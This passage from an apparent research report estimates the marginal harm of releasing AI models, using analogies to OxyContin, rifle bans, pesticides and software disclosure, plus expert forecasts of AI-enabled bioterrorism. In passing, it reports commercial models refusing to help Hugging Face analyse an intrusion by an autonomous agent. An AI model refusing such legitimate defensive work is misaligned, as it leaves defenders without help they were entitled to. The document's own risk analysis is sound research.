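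The five states may differ from the rest in many ways, including size, since four of them are among the country's largest. But the gap was even wider when the researchers compared those four with four other large states. They also could not find five other states where overdose deaths grew so slowly in all three periods. Supplies of hydrocodone, a similar opioid that mostly did not require the forms, were nearly identical in the two groups.

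The reason the gap lasted is less certain, since all five states had abandoned the forms by 2004. Alpert, Evans and colleagues attribute it to marketing. Purdue concentrated its sales visits on doctors who already prescribed a lot, so an early difference would have reinforced itself. Indiana and Michigan dropped their own triplicate programmes in 1994, two years before the launch, and their overdose deaths then grew much as they did in states that had never had the forms. This suggests that the forms had no lasting effect of their own. However, two states are a small sample, and the researchers' earliest state-by-state marketing data are from 2013, 17 years after the launch. Purdue was then still spending more per person on doctors outside the triplicate states.

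The launch of OxyContin had created many dependent users by 2010, and removing the original tablets sent some of them to heroin. As with booters, the withdrawal therefore did not simply reverse the effect of the launch. An analyst who used the reformulation to estimate that effect would wrongly conclude that OxyContin had done no harm, because removing the original tablets saved no lives. The formula at the start of this section would lead to the same mistake because it treats the number of people at risk, N, as fixed.

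### American rifles and Mexican homicides

From September 1994 to September 2004, US federal law banned the sale of many military-style semi-automatic weapons. The law had a ten-year limit from the beginning, so violence in Mexico did not cause it to expire. California kept a similar state ban, while Arizona, New Mexico and Texas had none.

*Cross-Border Spillover* (Dube, Dube and García-Ponce, 2013) used this difference to study homicides in Mexican municipalities from 2002 to 2006. After the ban ended, homicides rose more in places near crossings into the three unrestricted states than in places near California. The researchers estimate 238 additional homicides a year within 100 miles of the border, about 21% of all homicides there. Their other models give estimates from 181 to 330.

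The estimated increase in gun homicides alone is 235, almost the same as for all homicides, and homicides without guns did not change noticeably. This suggests that killers were not just replacing other weapons with rifles, since other homicides would then have fallen and the total would have changed little. The Mexican army also seized more rifles in the affected areas, while handgun seizures showed no clear change.

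The comparison group is the weakest part of the study. Of the 38 Mexican municipalities on the border, only three adjoin California, so an unusual year in one of them could distort the result. Drug cartels were also fighting over parts of the border at the time. Dube and colleagues adjusted for drug seizures, incomes and migration. The result held when they left out the municipalities closest to each of the other US border states in turn, but they had no others to use in place of the three next to California.

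If ending the ban raised homicides, introducing it in 1994 might have lowered them in the same places, but Dube and colleagues found no such fall. Although their estimate is imprecise, a fall as large as the later rise would be about two standard errors away from it, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The researchers' explanation is political. In the early 1990s, one party still controlled most of northern Mexico, and its officials tolerated particular cartels in return for bribes. Competitive elections later broke up these arrangements, and rival cartels began to fight for territory. Homicides rose more after 2004 where local elections had become more competitive, especially in areas with heavy drug trafficking, which supports this explanation. A simpler explanation could also be true. A ban on new sales does not remove the rifles people already have, so access falls slowly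 when a ban begins and can rise quickly when it ends.

### What made substitution high or low

Many suicidal crises are short. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* argues that a restriction works largely by delaying an attempt until the crisis has passed, and that some people will consider only one method. Both would mean that few people switch to another method, as in Sri Lanka. The intended readers of *Final Exit* were people with terminal illnesses, who may have planned for weeks or months. Changing the information available to them would be more likely to change their method than their decision to end their lives.

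Dependence has the opposite effect, because a delay does not end the craving. Alpert, Powell and Pacula cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users, in which 33% said they had replaced it with other drugs after the reformulation. Of those, 70% had switched to heroin, or about 23% of the whole sample. Only 3% reported giving up drugs altogether. The sample is small and came from people in treatment. Still, even a 23% switch can cancel the entire benefit if the new drug is a little over four times as deadly as the old one (0.23 × 4.35 ≈ 1).

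The available alternatives therefore matter as much as people's willingness to use them. Sri Lankan shops kept selling less toxic pesticides, so people who switched to those were more likely to survive. American opioid users could turn to an established heroin market, and later to fentanyl. Alpert, Powell and Pacula suggest restricting a drug and its close substitutes together, because people can still get the substitutes if only one product is restricted.

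Suppliers also responded differently, because nobody stood to profit from replacing toxic gas, whereas drug dealers profited from customers who left OxyContin. When authorities restricted particular methamphetamine ingredients, producers likewise switched to unregulated ones, and prices rose only briefly.

Organised suppliers still face risk and expense. Mexican cartels could in principle have bought rifles in Central America while the US ban was in force, or brought them through another part of the border. But smuggling over longer distances raised the risk of being caught, and rival cartels controlled some crossings. Reported profit margins on guns sold across the border were 300% to 500%. If the cartels had been able to get all the rifles they wanted elsewhere with little extra risk or expense, the end of the ban would have made no difference to them.

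## Whether findings from other domains carry over to AI

Researchers can borrow a design, meaning a way of finding a comparison group, from studies of booters, pesticides or painkillers. They can also borrow an estimate, such as the amount of substitution after Sri Lanka's pesticide bans.

A study design can carry over to AI even when the harm is very different. Like the reformulation of OxyContin, a worldwide release of model weights leaves no unaffected group, so researchers could again compare more and less exposed places. Before the release, they could test what share of the software used by hospitals, banks and schools the new model can attack. Afterwards, they could check whether intrusions rose most where that share was highest. As with OxyContin, this would measure the gap between more and less exposed organisations more reliably than the total effect. Norway's staggered broadband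 rollout is a better guide for a hosted model that its developer makes available country by country.

Researchers who borrow a study design have to defend its assumptions again, but they collect new data in the new setting. If they borrow an estimate instead, they collect no new data, so the estimate is right only if the effect is the same size in both settings. The economist Charles Manski writes in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025) that researchers may speculate at the end of a paper about whether the effect is the same, but do not quantify how much it might differ.

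### When an effect carries over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an effect *transportable* if researchers can calculate it for a new population from an experiment elsewhere and observations of the new population. Their first example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond equally in both cities, then

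P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z),

where the sum runs over the age groups z. Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that researchers assign the treatment x themselves, and the star marks New York. In words, take the result for each age group in Los Angeles, multiply it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the products.

The same reweighting applies to a model release. Suppose a release adds 1 percentage point to a novice's chance of success and 10 points to a skilled person's. If 90% of attackers are novices, the average effect is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 points. If half are novices, it is 5.5 points. Two research teams could therefore agree on the effect for each group and still report averages that differ almost threefold.

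The formula holds only if, among people with the same z, no other difference between the populations changes the result. This condition can easily fail when z is a stand-in for something else. If the Los Angeles researchers had recorded language skills instead of age, and New Yorkers acquired those skills earlier, people with equal skills in the two cities would differ in age and might respond differently. Laboratory experience is a similar stand-in. An undergraduate in a trial and a person planning an attack may both lack laboratory experience but differ in money, determination and general education, any of which could affect how much a model helps them.

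The release may also change who the attackers are. If it does, the formula should use each group's share of attackers after the release. Suppose 50 novices and 50 skilled people attempt a crime. A release raises the novices' success rate from 1% to 2% and the skilled group's from 20% to 30%, so successes rise from 10.5 to 16. If the release also attracts 400 new novices, there are 24 successes. The total more than doubles, although the average success rate falls from 10.5% to 4.8%. Reweighting trial results cannot show how many new attackers a release would attract.

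Reweighting also cannot account for a mechanism that was absent from the original domain. An AI agent can plan an attack, notice a mistake and try something else, whereas a book cannot answer a reader's questions and a booter only carries out the attack its customer orders. If nobody in the earlier data had the kind of help an agent gives, there is no group to give more weight to. Pearl and Bareinboim's method does not permit findings to be transferred between populations that share no mechanism at all.

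Small trials also leave out how people react to one another, and Manski points out that these reactions can make a full-scale programme turn out differently from an experiment. For example, a worldwide release might prompt software companies to patch faster, which a hacking trial with 157 participants does not do.

### Which differences matter

Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers find it safer to list threats to a comparison than to state the assumptions that would justify it. Every earlier case differs from AI in some way, so the differences below matter only if they change how much harm a release adds.

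| | Published software flaws | Booters | OxyContin | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains access | People able to write or copy attack code | Customers with little skill | Patients and people who misuse opioids | Anyone with the hardware or a host |
| Steps left before harm | Several | Almost none | Almost none | Few for fake images, many for biology |
| Use in preventing the harm | High | Low | None | High for software, lower elsewhere |
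| Can anyone reverse it? | No, but a patch removes the flaw | Partly, by closing sites | Partly, but dependence remains | No |
| Improvement | None | Gradual | None | Stronger models within months |
| Typical harm | Frequent, mostly small | Frequent, mostly small | Frequent, sometimes fatal | From small frauds to possible mass death |

When two tasks have different numbers of steps, a ratio could carry over from one to the other even if an absolute difference could not. Suppose a tool raises the success rate of one step from 10% to 50%. If that is the only step, 40 more attempts in every 100 succeed. If the attacker must also complete two other steps, each with a 10% chance of success, only four more in every 1,000 succeed. The overall success rate rises fivefold in both cases. This holds only if the tool's help with one step doesn't depend on the others and the attacker has some chance of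 completing each of them. If the attacker has no chance of completing one of the other steps, the overall success rate is zero with or without the tool.

Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running Kimi K3. The first people to run such a model themselves will therefore have little in common with teenagers who rent booters.

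Because model weights cannot be recalled once released, researchers will also have no takedowns to study as evidence. Of the earlier cases, the leak of Mirai's source code is the closest match, and its effect is unknown.

Rapid improvement in AI complicates even a well-chosen comparison. Powell and Pacula could follow the OxyContin reformulation for seven years because the product stayed the same. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. A seven-year study of one model would therefore mostly cover the years after better ones had replaced it. Tse and colleagues argue that a comparison at the time of release is not enough to determine how much harm will follow, and propose agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a new comparison.

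### The analogy with software flaws

Much of the case for openness in AI comes from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the vendor time to fix it. In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 and called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Critics of the decision used the same analogy. One of two Brown University students who published a replica objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

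Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that disclosing flaws works for software because of conditions that often don't hold for AI. Programmers can usually fix a software flaw completely within weeks, and automatic updates carry the fix to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own, so they learn less from its publication. Mechanical locks lack most of these advantages. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

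Many misuses of AI are more like the master key, because they exploit social habits. Criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that a software update cannot change. Software that detects synthetic voices might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth.

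They also expect publication to help mainly attackers of intermediate ability, in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", because the most capable would discover the knowledge anyway and the least capable can't apply it. Publishing weights as well as a research paper widens this zone, since it helps people who could not afford to train the model.

People who install a software patch protect themselves, but someone using a model to plan an attack has no reason to install an update that makes it refuse, and the intended victims can't install it on the attacker's computer (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, *Can Open Be Too Open?*, 2026). It may also be unclear whom to warn about a flaw in an AI model. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), the affected parties are usually fairly clear for a software flaw, while a flaw in an AI model may concern its developer, the owners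 of its training data and the people the data describe.

Supporters of release can accept all of this and reply that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get the capability. Commey puts the argument in a formula. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ a year, and the model would be worth q to it, then after t years a release would have added

q × e^(−λt)

to the group's expected capability. With Commey's illustrative rates, 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, the chance of still lacking a substitute after a year is 39% for an attacker and 50% for a defender. If the model is equally useful to both, a release adds more to defence.

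An incident in July 2026 shows that restrictions can hinder defenders. After an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, the company asked commercial models to help analyse the intrusion, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face staff then used their own copy of GLM-5.2 to finish the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded events.

Commey does not conclude that release is always better, because opportunists with no other route to the capability would gain almost all of q, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Open weights with safeguards gave the best result in 44% of them and permanently controlled access in 18%, but with wider ranges of values the shares were 33% and 32%. The best policy therefore depends on quantities that nobody has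 measured, such as how long each group takes to find a substitute.

The two papers also differ on which alternatives to count. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore the possibility that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and to choose the policy they would want their whole field to follow. Commey counts rival releases as substitutes. The right approach depends on who is deciding, as with the choice of baseline.

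For hacking, the comparison with software flaws is partly literal, because models find flaws that vendors can patch. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. Mozilla got the model before the public did. In the paper's mathematical model, defenders benefit from getting an AI before attackers do, but not from getting it at the same time. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, distribute it and wait for users to install it, whereas an attacker needs only a working exploit.

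That result follows largely from the assumption that defenders have more steps to complete, but the assumption is plausible. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. This used to take attackers days or weeks. AI is therefore also weakening the conditions that made disclosure safe for software.

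Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is convincing for impersonation and pathogens, where a model that helps attackers does little for defenders. It is weaker for hacking, where releasing a model can help either side and much depends on who gets it first.

### What carries over for each type of harm

Findings about booters carry over best to fraud and common cybercrime, because incidents are frequent enough to count and offenders readily switch tools. Easier access will probably draw in beginners, and closing one service will probably have only a short effect. The size of these effects is much less certain, because it depends on what criminals can already do. A Lawfare commentary describes an attacker who gave vague, low-skill prompts to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and argues that a model anyone can run locally, such as Qwen 3.6, could now do the same work. If so, releasing one more model adds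 little to routine hacking, even though AI as a whole may have added a lot.

Image abuse resembles booters in other ways. The user needs little skill and has almost nothing left to do once the tool works, and potential victims can't protect themselves by using the same generator. These similarities support the prediction that a free and easy tool creates new offenders, but not any particular estimate of how many. A temporary fall in image production reduces the harm to existing victims much less than a similar fall in denial-of-service attacks would, because an attack ends, whereas people can copy an image indefinitely.

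For attacks on critical systems, studies of software disclosure show what to measure, including the time from publication to the first attack and the share of computers patched. Their old figures do not carry over, because an attacker with a current model may need far less time to build an exploit. Defenders also gain from these models, so it is uncertain even which side benefits more. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. The shrinking gap between open and closed models also suggests an advantage for attackers, because it leaves defenders less time to prepare, as AISI warns in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

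No estimate from the earlier cases carries over to biological attack. *Final Exit* had no detectable effect on total suicides, but its readers, unlike biological attackers, didn't need a laboratory or months of skilled work. Substitution was low in Sri Lanka partly because suicidal crises are often short, so we can't infer from this whether a group that plans for a year would substitute. Trial designs do carry over, although trials don't measure the number of attempts or the defences against them. On defence, Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine.

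### Bounds on the effect

Even without a transferable estimate, researchers can calculate which effects are compatible with what they know. Economists call this *partial identification*, and Manski developed much of it. Researchers can use it, for example, when a trial covers only some of the relevant people. Suppose again that 90% of attackers are novices and that a release adds 1 point to their success rate, but that nobody has tested skilled attackers. The effect on skilled attackers could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points, so the average effect across all attackers is between −9.1 and 10.9 points. If the release can't lower skilled attackers' success rate, the average effect is between 0.9 and 10.9 points.

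The same approach works for a whole release. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts in the following year and 1,300 succeed. Each row of the table adds one assumption to those in the rows above it.

| Added assumption | Successes without the release | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|
| There would have been at most 20,000 attempts without it | 0 to 20,000 | −18,700 to 1,300 |
| The release did not reduce attempts | 0 to 10,000 | −8,700 to 1,300 |
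| The release did not lower the success rate | 0 to 1,300 | 0 to 1,300 |
| It raised attempts by at most 25% and at most doubled the success rate | 520 to 1,300 | 0 to 780 |

The assumption that the release did not reduce attempts is weak, yet it halves the width of the range. The narrower range still does not settle whether the release did any harm, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that bounds based on such weak assumptions often include zero. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each assumption narrows the range, as the table does, so that readers can use the range that rests only on assumptions they accept.

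Many readers might accept only the assumptions in the first two rows, since the third rules out any net benefit from defensive use. Stronger assumptions give narrower but less believable conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

Researchers can also replace the strict assumption of parallel trends with bounds on how far trends differ. In a study of American gun laws, *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, Manski and Pepper (2018) assumed only limits on how far outcomes could vary between places and over time. In the earlier invented example, exploited flaws rose from 40 to 70 a month in exposed software and by 75% in unexposed software. If the count for exposed software would have grown by between 65% and 85% without the release, it would have reached between 66 and 74, so the effect of the release is between −4 and +4 flaws a month.

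Findings from other domains can help set limits on an estimate. Substitution offset about 5% of the fall in pesticide suicides in Sri Lanka, and perhaps the whole benefit of reformulating OxyContin. If a developer withdraws a hosted tool that people used for 1,000 crimes a year, and the same range applies, the withdrawal prevents between 0 and 950 crimes a year. Using either study's figure alone would give false precision. The true effect could also fall outside this range, since people may switch to something worse.

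When only a range is available, Manski recommends choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the loss from not having taken the better option. Suppose the marginal harm is between 0 and 780 intrusions and the benefits of release are worth as much as preventing 300 intrusions. Releasing could be worse than withholding by up to 480 intrusions, and withholding could be worse than releasing by up to 300, so withholding is the better choice under this rule. If the benefits were worth 500, the figures would be 280 and 500, and releasing would be the better choice.

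For biological attack, even the rate of disasters with AI available is unknown. No such disaster has occurred in the four years since ChatGPT's release, which gives an upper bound of 0.75 a year. If AI has not lowered the rate, it has therefore added between 0 and 0.75 disasters a year. With an upper limit that high, the regret rule would forbid almost any release that might contribute to a disaster, mainly because the data are so weak.

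## Asking experts for estimates

For biological attack, the data are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 0.75 added disasters a year, a range too wide to guide most decisions. Analysts try to narrow such ranges by asking subject experts or skilled forecasters what they believe. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for collecting these beliefs as numbers and combining them. It can supply a figure, reliable or not, for any part of an estimate of marginal harm, including parts that trials can't measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

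### How an elicitation works

The organisers start by writing a question that events could settle, such as "What is the probability that an epidemic caused by people kills more than 100,000 in 2028?" This question specifies an event, a threshold and a period. "Will AI make bioterrorism more likely?" is too vague, because two people can both answer yes and mean very different things.

Participants then answer alone, since people tend to drift towards the view of whoever speaks first or is most senior. They write down a best estimate, a range and their reasons. The organisers circulate the answers and reasons, and everyone revises privately, since some participants will have misread the question and others will know of evidence that the rest had missed. After the last round, the organisers combine the answers into one figure.

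The *Delphi method*, which RAND developed in the 1950s, runs these steps over several rounds. A facilitator passes on anonymous summaries, so participants never argue face to face. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study usually takes three to four months. A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took several years. Open-weight models improve too quickly for estimates that take this long to produce.

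The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets participants talk between two rounds of private estimates. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) presents it for ecologists with small budgets. For each quantity, participants give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes first discourages people from choosing a number and then adding a token margin. In a natural resource management case study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) found that pooled judgements almost always beat individual ones, and that discussion between rounds helped clear up ambiguous wording.

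Roger Cooke's *classical model* gives some participants more weight than others. Besides the questions of interest, experts answer calibration questions from their field to which the organisers know the answers, or soon will. For each one, an expert states three values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the truth should land in the intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the observed shares sᵢ. Over N questions, the statistic

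2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

measures how far apart they are. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by luck, which comes approximately from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

With 20 questions, an expert gets an accuracy score of about 0.62 if 2, 8, 8 and 2 of the true answers fall into the four intervals. The score drops to about 0.0001 if five true answers fall into each interval, because half of them are then outside the expert's 90% ranges. Each expert's weight is the accuracy score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, and experts below a cut-off get no weight.

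Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of structured expert judgment between 2006 and 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. It is less clear whether giving more weight to the experts who perform better improves the combined estimate. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when the same questions were used to set the weights and judge the result. When the researchers held some questions back for the test, the performance-weighted combination was less statistically accurate than the equally weighted one. Suitable calibration questions are also hard to find for AI misuse. A virologist who can predict how many students will grow cells successfully may know nothing about how many people want to start an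 epidemic.

### Combining the answers

For rare events, how experts' estimates are averaged can matter more than which experts are asked. Suppose five people put the yearly probability of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.3%, more than seven times as high. Without the 10% answer, the mean would be 0.35%.

Someone who thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the overall probability is then the average of the five answers. The median is safer if the 10% might come from carelessness or a misreading. But it stays at 0.3% whether the highest answer is 2% or 90%, which is a serious drawback if the expert who gave that answer knows something the others don't. The geometric mean is 0.31% here, but it is very sensitive to tiny numbers. If the lowest answer were 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the geometric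 mean would fall to 0.12%, although hardly anyone can tell those two probabilities apart.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the best-known survey to collect estimates on AI and biology, from 2025. It covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first overall and then under 13 assumptions about what AI could do.

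The median expert gave 0.3% overall, and 1.5% assuming that by early 2026 AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

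The institute also asked about safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. With safeguards, the median fell to 0.4%. These safeguards would require frontier models to stay closed and be protected against users who try to get round refusals, and would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. On these medians, the safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that the capability adds. But the 0.4% applies to all the safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much closed weights alone would reduce the risk. DNA screening would also stop some attackers who never use AI.

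Subtracting 0.3% from 1.5% and reporting that AI adds 1.2 percentage points can misrepresent what the experts think, as these three invented experts show.

| | Overall | If AI passes the test | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.4 points |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |
| Expert C | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.1 points |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.1 points |

The medians are the same as in the real study and differ by 1.2 points, yet two of the three experts think the capability adds only 0.1 points. A study of marginal harm should first calculate the increase each expert estimates, then combine those increases.

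### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

A forecaster who hears that AI will pass a hard virology test by 2026 also gets evidence about other things that affect epidemic risk. If AI passes the test, progress in biotechnology is probably faster too, and rules are perhaps laxer. Suppose there is a 10% chance of fast progress in biotechnology, with a yearly epidemic risk of 2%, and a 90% chance of slow progress, with a risk of 0.2%. Suppose also that AI passes the test in 70% of cases with fast progress and 10% of cases with slow progress, and never affects the risk. The overall risk is then 0.38%, but the risk given that AI passes the test is 0.99%. A perfectly rational forecaster would therefore report that the risk more than doubles if AI passes the test, even though AI causes none of the increase.

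The overall figure averages over worlds with the capability and worlds without it, so it isn't the risk in a world without the capability either. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test. To be consistent, the expert must think a pass is at most 20% likely, since 0.2 × 1.5% already makes 0.3%. If the expert thinks a pass is 10% likely, the risk without one must be about 0.17%, and the difference between the risks with and without a pass is about 1.33 percentage points.

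Experts could estimate the causal effect of a single decision if they were asked to compare two scenarios that are identical up to a date and then differ only in that decision, such as whether a named developer publishes a model's weights in March or keeps the model closed. The institute's question about the VCT concerned AI capability in general, regardless of who had it, so the answers are little help in estimating the effect of one more release, particularly if similar weights are already public.

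o3 met the condition in the institute's question when it matched the virologists in April 2025, so consistent forecasters should have raised their estimates to about 1.5%. A later survey suggests that they did not. After August 2025, the institute asked a new group of 77 people about a slightly broader event, an outbreak that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028. The median was again 0.3%. One possible reason is that the respondents were different people, some of whom may not have known about o3's result. Another likely reason is that passing the test seemed more important as a hypothetical than it did once a model had done it.

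### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

The later survey also produced a rare set of judgements about AI uplift that could be scored against a real result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the 77 respondents to predict the main result of the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues before it was published. The differences and ratios below come from group medians.

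| | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The 30 biosecurity experts came between the other two groups. Superforecasters were clearly closest on the two success rates, and virologists did worst, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The ranking is uncertain because none of the differences the researchers tested was statistically significant, and the order held in a little more than 75% of the samples they simulated from the data.

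The gap between the two rates matters more for estimating marginal harm than either rate alone. The virologists estimated this gap about as well as the superforecasters did. Their estimate was slightly further off in percentage points but closer as a ratio.

The trial also disproves less of what the forecasters believed than the table suggests. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%, so the predictions of 16%, 27% and 40% for the AI group were too high. But the trial was too small to rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances.

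Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. A small revision is reasonable, because the trial studied novices, and an outbreak could also come from a laboratory accident or an attack by skilled people.

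Parry and colleagues then asked what a repeat of the trial with 2026 models would imply. If 5% of the AI group succeeded again, the median outbreak risk was 0.3%. With 25% succeeding it was 0.7%, and with 50% it was 1.3%. These answers lie close to a straight line,

risk = 0.2% + 0.02 × success rate,

which gives 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. Read literally, about two-thirds of the present risk has nothing to do with novices who use AI, and each further 10 points of novice success adds 0.2 points. The line joins medians of different people's conditional forecasts, so it shares the problems described above, but it does show roughly how much weight forecasters give to novices' laboratory skill.

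After seeing the result, respondents expected a 7% success rate with AI in a 2026 repeat, and half of them answered between 6% and 7.5%. They agreed much more closely than the evidence justifies. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, the result of another trial with 77 people would vary by chance by about three percentage points either way. The forecasters may have agreed so closely because they had all just seen the same result and one another's answers.

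### The record on earlier questions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but neither beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which made it somewhat better than assuming no change but no better than extending the trend.

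Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave an 8.6% chance. Across four questions about AI test results, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts assigned 24.6%.

Superforecasters did worst on AI's test scores and best on the laboratory trial, but they may have no special insight into either. They would get both results if they generally expected little change, since the scores rose quickly and the novices hardly benefited. The two surprises also cast doubt on the 1.5% figure, because experts had treated success on the VCT as a sign of serious danger. Hong and colleagues gave novices o3, a model that had already succeeded on the VCT, and found no significant effect.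 The danger could still come from skilled users, whom the trial did not include.

The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Readers therefore can't use short-run accuracy, the most obvious test, to choose between groups whose estimates differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median biosecurity expert put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%.

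The reasons behind such numbers can be more useful than the numbers. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams describes disputes over whether the historical rate of biological attacks should include failed and suspected attempts. Most forecasters counted only successful attacks that met the question's threshold, which gave a rate of zero for most questions. Williams also noticed a possible inconsistency. Biosecurity experts saw more danger overall than superforecasters did, yet predicted fewer attacks with over 100,000 deaths by 2050. The experts may have had other routes to disaster in mind, or may not have checked their answers for consistency. Only seven of the experts completed the final survey.

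### A Delphi study of 272 experts

A much larger panel has given much higher estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI and its risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. For each of 24 risks, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

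The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations add no new precautions. For weapons and cyberattacks, it estimated a 21% chance without new precautions (95% interval 15% to 28%) and a 12% chance with "pragmatic" precautions.

A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, some 15 times the 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic. The event is broader, because it includes costly cyberattacks, but the method also pushes the figure up. Saeri and colleagues report means. If three-quarters of a panel said 5% and the rest said 69%, the mean would be 21%, far above what most of the panel believed. Participants also rated only the risks they knew about, and people who worry about a risk are more likely to study it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They add that the figures agree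 with those from forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, which for weapons and cyberattacks would allow a probability as low as about 2% over five years.

The categories also overlap. An AI system that helped to make a biological weapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks as if they were independent, because the outcomes are probably correlated. Under that assumption, 18 risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

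The study is useful for ranking risks and showing where specialists disagree. The fall from 21% to 12% is the panel's estimate of the effect of precautions. The study does not estimate marginal harm, because both scenarios include AI.

### Language models as panellists

Lorenz and Fritz replaced the human panel in a Delphi study with five copies of a language model, each told to play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another copy acted as facilitator. This makes such a study cheap enough to repeat whenever the evidence changes.

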